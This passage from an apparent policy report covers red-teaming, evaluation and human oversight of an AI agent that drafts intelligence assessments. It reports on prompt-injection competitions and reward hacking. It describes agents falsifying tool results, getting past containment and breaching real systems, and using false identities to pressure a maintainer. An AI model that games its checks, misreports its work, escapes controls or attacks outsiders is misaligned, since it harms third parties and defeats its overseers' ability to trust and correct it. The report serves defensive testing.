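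The strongest follow-up is *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In their competition, 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times across 41 scenarios. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer.

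Even a 0.5% success rate is a problem for an agent that reads many documents. If an opponent plants 100 documents and each has an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The real figure could be much lower, because the contest participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the participants had not run out of ideas, and a foreign intelligence service could work on one target for a year rather than the contest's three weeks.

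An opponent could also buy access to a resistant commercial model, develop attacks on it and use them against an agency's agent. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. The agency's testers should develop attacks this way too, because an old list of attacks will make a new model look safer than it is.

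### The advice from CISA, NSA and their partners

No current defence stops every injection, so official advice focuses on limiting what a hijacked agent can do. The fullest version is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks into five classes.

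| Class of risk | What it covers | How it could arise with the example agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | A junior analyst uses the agent to obtain reports that the analyst isn't cleared to read |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only at the start | An analyst loses access to a file at noon, but the agent can still read it that evening |
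| Behaviour | An agent takes harmful shortcuts, misreads its instructions or obeys an outsider | Asked to save time, the agent stops searching the slowest database |
| Structural | Links between agents, tools and data spread a fault | One mistranslation enters every draft that uses the translation agent |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Three tools keep separate logs, and investigators can't put the steps in order |

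The main remedy for the first class is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The agencies recommend fresh checks before each privileged action and permissions that expire when a job ends. The example agent could read reports only on its two regions, only for the analyst who asked, and only until the draft was finished. To limit the damage if something still goes wrong, operators should isolate high-risk agents from others and deny agents write access to logs. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

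The agencies also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending access in stages as test results justify it. In one sentence they go further, advising organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read strictly, this advice rules out the example agent, because its archive is full of secret reports. NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April, five weeks before NSPM-11 required it to help speed up the use of AI.

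The guidance is advisory, so a programme can depart from it, but should explain where and why in its assurance case. A cautious team might first run the example agent on published news alone. After two months, it could add secret reports on one region if the agent had resisted the red team's attacks, and it would have rehearsed how to withdraw that access. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

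### Scoping and scoring a red-team exercise

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf. Before it starts, the team and the owner agree on who the opponent is, what that opponent knows and can write, which outcomes count as harm, and what the team must leave alone. The owner also names the person who can stop the exercise. For the example agent, the opponent might be a foreign service that can publish articles and plant captured documents but cannot alter the archive's software. The harmful outcomes might be a draft that understates a troop movement, an attempt to send secret material outside the agency, and a run that never finishes.

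An agency can choose how much the red team knows. If the team can read the agent's instructions, it will find weaknesses faster, and its success rate will be closer to a worst case. If it knows only what a foreign intelligence service could learn, the rate will be more realistic but will depend heavily on how hard the team tried. An agency with time for only one exercise should usually let the team read the instructions, since they can leak.

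The scoring rules also affect the result. Dziemian and colleagues used software to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model to grade how well its final reply hid the attack. In the human contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task. Both rules suit an opponent who wants to stay hidden. Neither gives credit for an attack that only stops the agent from working, which might be all an opponent needs in the first days of a war.

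An attack's success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the 2026 competition could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A team comparing two red-team reports should first check that both use the same denominator.

Suppose a red team plants 40 documents with hidden instructions and 40 forged reports, and runs the example agent five times on each.

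| Result | Hidden instructions | Forged reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Attack had its intended effect on the agent | 24 (12%) | 90 (45%) |
| Permissions or the citation check stopped it | 15 | 0 |
| A reviewer stopped it | 6 | 50 |
| Bad draft reached the customer | 3 (1.5%) | 40 (20%) |

A programme that tested only hidden instructions would report 1.5% and miss the much larger problem of forgeries, which pass the citation check. The competitions described above measured only hijacking, so an agency has to measure for itself how often forgeries would mislead an agent.

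The 24 successful injections came from 13 of the 40 documents. An opponent who found one of those 13 could plant it repeatedly, so the team should report the share of documents that worked at least once (33%) as well as the share of runs in which an injection succeeded.

It should also rerun the ordinary questions with the defences switched on, because a filter that quarantined every foreign-language document would stop most attacks but make the agent useless. After engineers fix the weaknesses, the red team needs to write new attacks, because the engineers may have blocked only the old ones.

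### Questions the model has already seen

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. This is a particular danger for intelligence questions, because agencies test their agents on past events whose outcomes they know, and newspapers covered many of those events. A model trained afterwards may have learned what happened, which would make its draft look far-sighted. The agent won't have that help when it assesses future events.

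Without the supplier's training data, it is hard to prove that a model memorised an answer, but a model that looks one up during the test leaves a trace in the log. CAISI searched its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 cyber security challenges, and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet three times and o3, another OpenAI model, once. It found no cases for the other models. A team that looked only at the scores would have counted these four cases as skill.

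To check for memorised answers, a test team can disconnect the archive and ask only whether each event happened. If half of the events happened, guessing would get about 50 of 100 questions right. A model that gets 70 of 100 right for events before its training ended, but only 52 of 100 for later events, is probably remembering some of the earlier ones. The team should rely on the later questions and keep writing new ones as suppliers release newer models.

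### Faulty tasks and faulty scoring

Some test tasks are broken. CAISI had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software weaknesses, had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some of those tasks may have no known solution. Broken tasks lower a good agent's score and can push an agent towards routes that its testers never intended.

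A person should complete each task by the intended route, using only the material and tools that the agent will have. If an analyst can't answer a question from the archive, the question should be classed as unanswerable.

The scorer also needs to be tested, especially if it is a language model. The team can give it 50 drafts that senior analysts consider sound and 50 that the analysts have deliberately spoiled. Suppose it passes 48 of the sound drafts and 20 of the spoiled ones. An agent 88% of whose drafts were sound would then score about 89%, and an agent 60% of whose drafts were sound would score about 74%. The scores would show a gap of about 16 points instead of the real 28, and the worse agent might seem good enough to buy.

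### Agents that satisfy the scorer

Developers often train models by rewarding results that an automatic scorer accepts. A model can learn to get the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST warns that evaluators increasingly face the same problem, because models that learned such strategies in training may look for loopholes in tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that reward hacking became more evident in early and mid 2025.

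The most extreme known case of cheating by agents occurred in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate to the scorer, although many already had the answers they needed. OpenAI says its scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to pass.

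In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents had deliberately falsified tool results. The examples the investigators saw were crude trials that a reader would easily notice, and they found no successful change to the master copy of the transcripts. But testers use transcripts to work out what an agent did, so even crude falsification is a reason to keep an independent record on a machine the agent can't reach.

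An agent that drafts assessments has easier ways to score well than doing good analysis. If the scorer rewards citations, the agent may cite ten reports where two would do. If it rewards caution, the agent may call everything "roughly even". Testers can write a draft with many citations and careful wording but no substance, and see whether it passes.

Testers should also search the logs for shortcuts. CAISI (2025) gives each transcript to three language models, with a description of the task and the kinds of cheating to look for. Each model rates its confidence that the agent cheated on a scale from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. A small team could copy this method and have analysts read the flagged runs, along with a random sample of the rest to see what the models miss. NIST (2025) advises testers to close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules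 clearly. If a task forbids web searches, the agent's instructions should say so.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave better, or just differently, when its input looks like a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, but they give no figure for how often this happens.

A model's guess about whether it is in a simulation can determine whether it takes a harmful action. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a piece of malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation and published it. In a different test, a newer research model realised that its target was real and stopped. The conditions differed between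 the two tests, so they can't establish that newer models are safer.

The software around the model also makes a large difference. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Testers should therefore run the version they plan to field, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model recognising a test, because much else also changed.

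A team can check directly whether an agent recognises tests by preparing matched questions in two forms. One form has obvious signs of a test, such as numbered items and an invented user. The other arrives through the normal interface, among real requests, with realistic names and times. Suppose the example agent makes every needed search on 184 of 200 obvious test questions (92%) and on 162 of 200 disguised ones (81%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, and the 81% is a better guide to how the agent will behave at work. Testers should also search the logs for remarks about being tested, though the model may recognise a test without writing that down.

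### The tests that reached real systems

The ExploitGym tests that produced the cheating also produced the most serious incident. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' products have. Agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and used an unauthorised shared message board. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, their most common stated aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

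OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company already monitored the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the monitor after studying this incident. The METR and Redwood investigation did not examine the safeguards or OpenAI's response.

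The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment had left it open, so the models did not have to break out. One model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

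The *Incident Report* from AISI, which tests frontier models for the British government, covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm to anyone outside, and its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

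Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, or 21% of the 43 runs with that model. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because all the runs belonged to one exercise and some had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means. The runs were also not independent, since later agents reused material that an earlier one had left online.

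### What a test range needs

All three organisations were testing the ability to attack computers, with safeguards reduced. These cases are weak evidence about how often an agent that drafts assessments would do anything similar, because its task is very different. They are much stronger evidence about test ranges, because in each case the people in charge misjudged what their range would allow.

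Written instructions to the agent do not close a network connection, so before each series of tests, and again after any change, someone other than the builder should try to reach outside networks from inside the range. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. For the example agent, testers should replace the links to allied services and satellite tasking with dummies that record each request and return a plausible reply. Contracts with outside test firms should name who checks each connection, since Anthropic and its partner both missed the open one.

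The range also needs live monitoring and a person with the authority to stop a run. After its incident, OpenAI told staff who respond to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping by default would have been useful on 27 June. Each run should start from a clean copy with no storage that other runs can write to. The task should state what is out of bounds and let the agent report that it can't finish, without a penalty if the task really is impossible.

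Hostile-input tests on an intelligence range create a risk that the red team's forged reports will leak into the live archive. The forgeries are designed to fool analysts, and a leaked one could do so for years. The team should keep a register of every forgery and store it outside the range. After the tests, the team should search the live archive for the forgeries and destroy the test copy.

Tighter containment can make a range less realistic, and an agent may then more easily recognise that it is being tested. Testers can restore some realism by replaying recorded responses from the live databases, including delays and errors. They can then let the agent work on live, read-only data with a person watching, and compare its behaviour there with its behaviour in the range.

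## Testing the people and the agent together

The tests described so far cover the agent and its software, but an analyst decides whether each draft goes to a customer. In the red-team example, forged reports misled the agent in 90 runs, and reviewers let 40 of the resulting drafts through. An office therefore has to test its reviewers as well as its agent, a task that falls under the Pentagon's human-systems category. Such tests are rare. Rheault et al. (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, call human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in open-source intelligence (analysis of publicly available material). The only directly relevant result they cite comes from a test with a sample of 10, in which expert reviewers judged adversarial reports on cyber threats genuine as often as authentic ones.

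### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of sound drafts that they reject or needlessly rewrite. Reliance is well calibrated when both rates are low. An office needs to measure both, because a reviewer who rejects every draft has an over-reliance rate of zero but an under-reliance rate of 100%.

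The approval rate, which most offices already record, is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers accept 950. They may have rejected all 50 wrong drafts. But reviewers who rejected 50 drafts at random would have the same approval rate, and they would typically accept 47 or 48 of the wrong ones.

Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. A reviewer may also accept a wrong draft because ten minutes was too short to check it, or because nothing on the screen contradicted it. Training in scepticism won't help much in those cases.

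In ordinary work nobody knows which drafts are wrong, so nobody can calculate either rate. A seeded-error test makes the calculation possible by planting drafts that the testers already know to be wrong or sound. Suppose the office plants 40 wrong drafts and 200 sound ones in its reviewers' queue over several months.

| Planted drafts | Number | Accepted | Sent back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong: a citation doesn't support its sentence | 20 | 2 | 18 |
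| Wrong: the agent skipped a search or misread an empty result | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Sound: senior analysts checked the draft beforehand | 200 | 170 | 30 |

The over-reliance rate is 40% (16 of 40) and the under-reliance rate is 15% (30 of 200). With only 40 wrong drafts, the true over-reliance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The results for each kind of error are more informative than the average, because these reviewers are good at finding faults by opening a citation but poor at finding those that require redoing part of the search, such as the empty rail query behind the 4th Brigade draft. A team that planted only bad citations would have reported a catch rate of 90%.

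### Running a seeded-error test

The planted errors should copy mistakes the agent has made, which the team can take from its test logs. Reviewers should know that the office plants errors but not which drafts contain them. The software must hold back every draft with a planted error, whatever the reviewer decides. It must also reveal the error as soon as the reviewer has decided, or the reviewer may remember a false claim about a foreign army and repeat it to a colleague.

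Testers should also record why a reviewer sent a draft back, because someone who returns it for a clumsy opening paragraph has not caught the invented source on page three. It is better to use the results to fix the process than to discipline individuals, because reviewers who fear punishment can protect themselves by sending back sound drafts, which would raise the under-reliance rate.

Planting errors can also change how well reviewers catch them. If the agent is wrong in 2% of drafts and the office plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see errors about twice as often as they otherwise would and may stay more alert. A one-month test could therefore overstate how well reviewers will catch errors once the planting stops. Planting errors permanently at a low, steady rate avoids this problem, because reviewers then keep working under the conditions that were tested.

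### When a better agent makes review worse

Suppose the example agent produces 1,000 drafts a year and a new model cuts its error rate from 5% to 2%. Reviewers who rarely find a mistake start to read less closely.

| Agent and reviewers | Wrong drafts | Caught | Reach a customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model, reviewers catch 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| New model, reviewers still catch 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
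| New model, reviewers catch 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

With the new model, the agent makes 60% fewer errors, but customers receive only 20% fewer. If the reviewers had stayed as alert as before, customers would have received 12 fewer wrong drafts a year. They receive only 4 fewer, so two-thirds of the gain is lost. If the reviewers stopped checking altogether, 20 wrong drafts a year would reach customers, as many as with the old model.

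The figures are invented, but there is evidence for the mechanism. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The catch rate could also fall because the new model has stopped making the easy mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. To tell which explanation is right, the team can plant errors of the same difficulty before and after the change of model. If reviewers catch fewer of the planted errors after the change, their attention has probably slipped.

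### Experiments with members of the public and cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security setting, a survey of 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation was labelled as coming from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the label also described that adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. No real AI system was involved, and Horowitz and Kahn randomly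 chose whether the advice was right.

The predicted chance of switching to the algorithm's answer was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those in the middle of the scale and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to algorithms among novices, over-reliance among people who know a little, and better calibration among people who know a lot. But switching is the right choice when the algorithm is correct, so these figures are only indirect evidence of how often people accept wrong advice.

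The cadet study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looks separately at right and wrong AI advice. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 public survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted and the results were adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

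This is encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the difference comes from military training. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the two surveys were also three years apart, and exposure to AI grew quickly in that time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. Cadets are also students with little or no experience of command.

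The results on under-reliance are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. The cadet figure covers 516 trials, which is close to the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), so it appears to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the advice. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the same answer from the algorithm and stuck with it would count as rejecting the advice. An office running its own test should calculate its rates only from cases in which the first answer and the advice differ.

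### Experiments with serving personnel and experts

The largest recent study of soldiers found strong evidence that they are averse to using algorithms, whereas most critics fear they will trust them too much. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of an AI system that supports military targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the aversion was especially evident when a strike risked high collateral damage, and features that explained the system's output reduced it.

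Making officers less averse to a system's recommendations helps only when those recommendations are right. An explanation that makes officers more willing to accept every recommendation reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. Reluctance to follow a machine when many civilians could die may also be reasonable caution. A programme that wants to copy the explanations should include wrong recommendations in its tests and check whether officers still reject them.

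Experiments with intelligence analysts are scarcer. *Generative AI Literacy Training* (2026) recruited 32 through a laboratory at North Carolina State University and found that training made them better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. This task is only a small part of reviewing an agent's draft, but the design suits an office with few analysts to spare, because each analyst served as their own comparison and made about 80 judgements. Since each analyst made so many, the 2,544 judgements provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

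Wargames can also be used to compare the choices experts and language models make in the same crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played in 48 teams, advising a US president after a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

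The game did not test whether the experts would have noticed or corrected a model's bad advice, and all three models are now old. But its results give reason for caution about simulating reviewers to save analysts' time. The models' simulated players debated with what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Testers would learn little from such a panel about how a tired analyst and a sceptical one differ.

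### Whether the team beats its better member

Testers have to compare the team with analysts working alone and with the agent working alone, as DIU wanted Mystic Depot to do, because a good catch rate doesn't establish that the office should combine people with the agent at all.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. Each result is expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

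The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, the value of having an analyst check an agent's output depends on the analyst's own skill.

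Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shows nearly the same pattern across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. The main finding is more credible because it agrees with the earlier review, which shares almost no studies with the update.

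Neither average applies directly to the example agent. The 2024 review found losses on tasks where people choose between set options (g = −0.27), and a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero on tasks where they create something (g = 0.19). Drafting an assessment is creative work, but accepting or rejecting a draft is a choice between options, so the losses are more relevant to an office whose analysts mainly approve drafts. The office can test whether its analysts and the agent do better together than either does alone by giving some questions to analysts, some to the agent and some to both, and having senior analysts grade the results without knowing who wrote them.

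### Patriot and Aegis

Training and doctrine can make people over-rely on a system even when its controls leave them in charge. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, and both can run with a person identifying each target, with software recommending targets for a person to engage, or fully automatically with a person able to intervene.

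The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Critics said its training relied on "rote drills", and operators remembered the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the engagement. The confirmation step, meant to prevent such errors, worked as designed, but the operator trusted the machine.

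The operators also faced far more aircraft than missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board finding that the first 30 days of combat involved nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. Even a system that rarely mistook an aircraft for a missile would have had thousands of chances to do so for each real attack. Training that emphasised fast reactions to missiles prepared operators poorly for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

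The Navy put more weight on people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each contact, even when Aegis could do so automatically, and the training material warns that parts of the system can fail. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

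A few incidents 15 years apart can't establish that the Army's doctrine caused over-reliance and the Navy's caused under-reliance. The Navy manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote dates from 1991, after the Vincennes disaster, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The comparison does show that very similar technology can fail in opposite ways, and that having a person at the controls did not prevent either failure. For the example agent, the equivalent of Patriot's default mode might be an "approve" button that is already highlighted, or a target of 20 reviews a day.

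### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Showing sources** is the most obvious remedy for a reviewer who doesn't open citations, but the studies above mostly tested explanations. An explanation is more text from the system under review, whereas a source passage beside each claim lets the reviewer check the claim against something the agent didn't write. The 2024 review found no significant effect from explanations. The 2026 update links them to larger gains over people working alone, but this analysis was exploratory and other differences between the experiments could account for the result. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which concludes that the best designs get users to verify outputs independently, and that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. This favours sources over explanations, though sources won't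 reveal that the agent skipped a search.

**Stating confidence.** The 2024 review found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence either. An office could also tell reviewers how much testing the system has had. In the aircraft experiments, cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. In the comparable public sample, the rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets respond to justified confidence. But the advice was equally accurate in both cases, so the cadets were responding to a claim that had no bearing on its accuracy. A confidence figure could do harm unless the office has checked that drafts marked "90% confident" are right about 90% of the time.

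**Answering first.** Before opening the 4th Brigade draft, the analyst could write down a likelihood and the checks that any sound answer needs, such as rail, roads and recent imagery. The missing imagery would then stand out. There is little direct evidence that this works, although it sounds sensible and the record of first answers would make reliance easier to measure. Everyone in both aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, so the results cannot show what difference answering first made. Analysts who answer first may also become too reluctant to accept a better answer.

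**Slowing the decision.** In the harder rounds of the 2023 experiment, participants switched to the AI's answer more often, by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds gave participants less time, hid the aircraft more heavily and always came last, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The Vincennes disaster suggests that pressure matters, but a bored reviewer could spend a compulsory five-minute wait on something else.

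Warnings, another common choice, have a mixed record. After US regulators examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla updated the software in two million cars in December 2023 to add more prominent alerts for inattentive drivers. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report.

Dividing the work has somewhat better support than any of these. The 2026 update found larger gains when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, both over people alone and over the better of person and AI. This finding was also exploratory, and the 2024 review included only three experiments that fixed the division in advance. In the example office, the agent might find and summarise reports while the analyst chooses the likelihood.

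Since the evidence is thin, an office should test a remedy before making it compulsory. It can assign reviewers at random to the old procedure or the new one and plant the same errors in the drafts each group reviews. It would need about 80 planted errors under each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60% to 80%. It would need more if a few reviewers handled most of the errors. It should also track the under-reliance rate and the time per draft.

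### When the machine is too fast to review

The main objection to this is that people can't review solutions as fast as software produces them. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment on battle management, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours.

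Human review may lower the quality of plans as well as take time. Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in a later experiment in the series, AI tools drew up plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard. If the gap were that large in real operations, the meta-analyses suggest that human overrides could easily make the plans worse. But the 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover such a complex scenario.

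The usual reply is that people can review goals, permissions and samples instead of every output. An analyst can read the example agent's search plan before a run and notice that it covers only railways. Correcting the plan then prevents errors in every later step. Software can enforce permissions however fast the agent works. Reviewers can then read a random sample of outputs in full, along with every output that would inform a serious decision.

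Sampling estimates how often the agent is wrong but doesn't stop a particular error. Suppose reviewers read 300 of 6,000 recommendations and find no serious fault. If they catch every serious fault in the sample, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, or 60 of the 6,000. If they catch only 60% of faults, the bound rises to about 1.7%, or 100. The office therefore still needs seeded errors to measure how many faults its reviewers catch. Sampling is reasonable for sorting news reports, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but it isn't enough for strikes, which nobody can undo.

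The objection is also weaker for intelligence assessments than for air defence. A minister can't read 6,000 papers an hour, so nobody needs to approve them that fast, even if an agent can write them. Even in the Air Force experiment, the 6,000 solutions came to about 300 for each problem, and a commander needs to compare only a few. But software chooses which few, and Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop* that such ranking and filtering constrain a commander's judgement before the commander sees anything. A random sample should therefore include options that the software ranked low.

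Annett and Giordano also warn that as human authority moves into design and authorisation, responsibility spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and it becomes harder to say who answers for a result. An office that moves its review to these earlier stages should record who approved each goal, set of permissions and sampling rate, and name the person who must reconsider them when conditions change. Patriot's default mode was one such early decision. It suited a war with many incoming missiles, but someone needed to reconsider it once nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

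## Letting outsiders check the results

By this stage, the people who want to field the example agent hold most of the evidence about it. The analysts who will use the agent and the legislators who pay for it have good reason to check that evidence. But the archive, the test questions and sometimes the mission are secret, so the agency can't publish everything. In practice, transparency has to mean giving each audience enough information to do its job. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) takes this approach in *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), which tells teams to fit explanations to each group's needs and, when they have good reason to withhold full details, to find another way to give people sufficient understanding.

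### What each audience needs to see

| Audience | What it has to decide | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operators | Whether to rely on a particular draft | Known failures, with examples they would recognise |
| Independent testers with clearance | Whether the results are right | Methods, tasks, raw results and the agent itself |
| Inspectors and auditors | Whether the programme did what it claims | The dated test plan, records of every run and the approval |
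| Legislators | Whether to fund, limit or stop the system | A summary that includes known failures, with a secret annex |
| Allies | How far to trust shared assessments | Methods, the model's name and version, and failures that affect shared work |
| The public | Whether officials are acting responsibly | A summary with numbers, who tested, and who accepted the remaining risk |

Analysts who review the example agent's drafts need to know that the agent sometimes skips a search or misreads an empty result, and that reviewers accepted 14 of the 20 planted drafts with such faults. The 400 raw results are of little use to them. The minister who reads the finished assessment also relies on the agent. MOD requires products made with AI to be clearly identified as such. For high-risk products, it also wants whoever owns the risk of the decision to have information on the AI's development, use and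 assurance.

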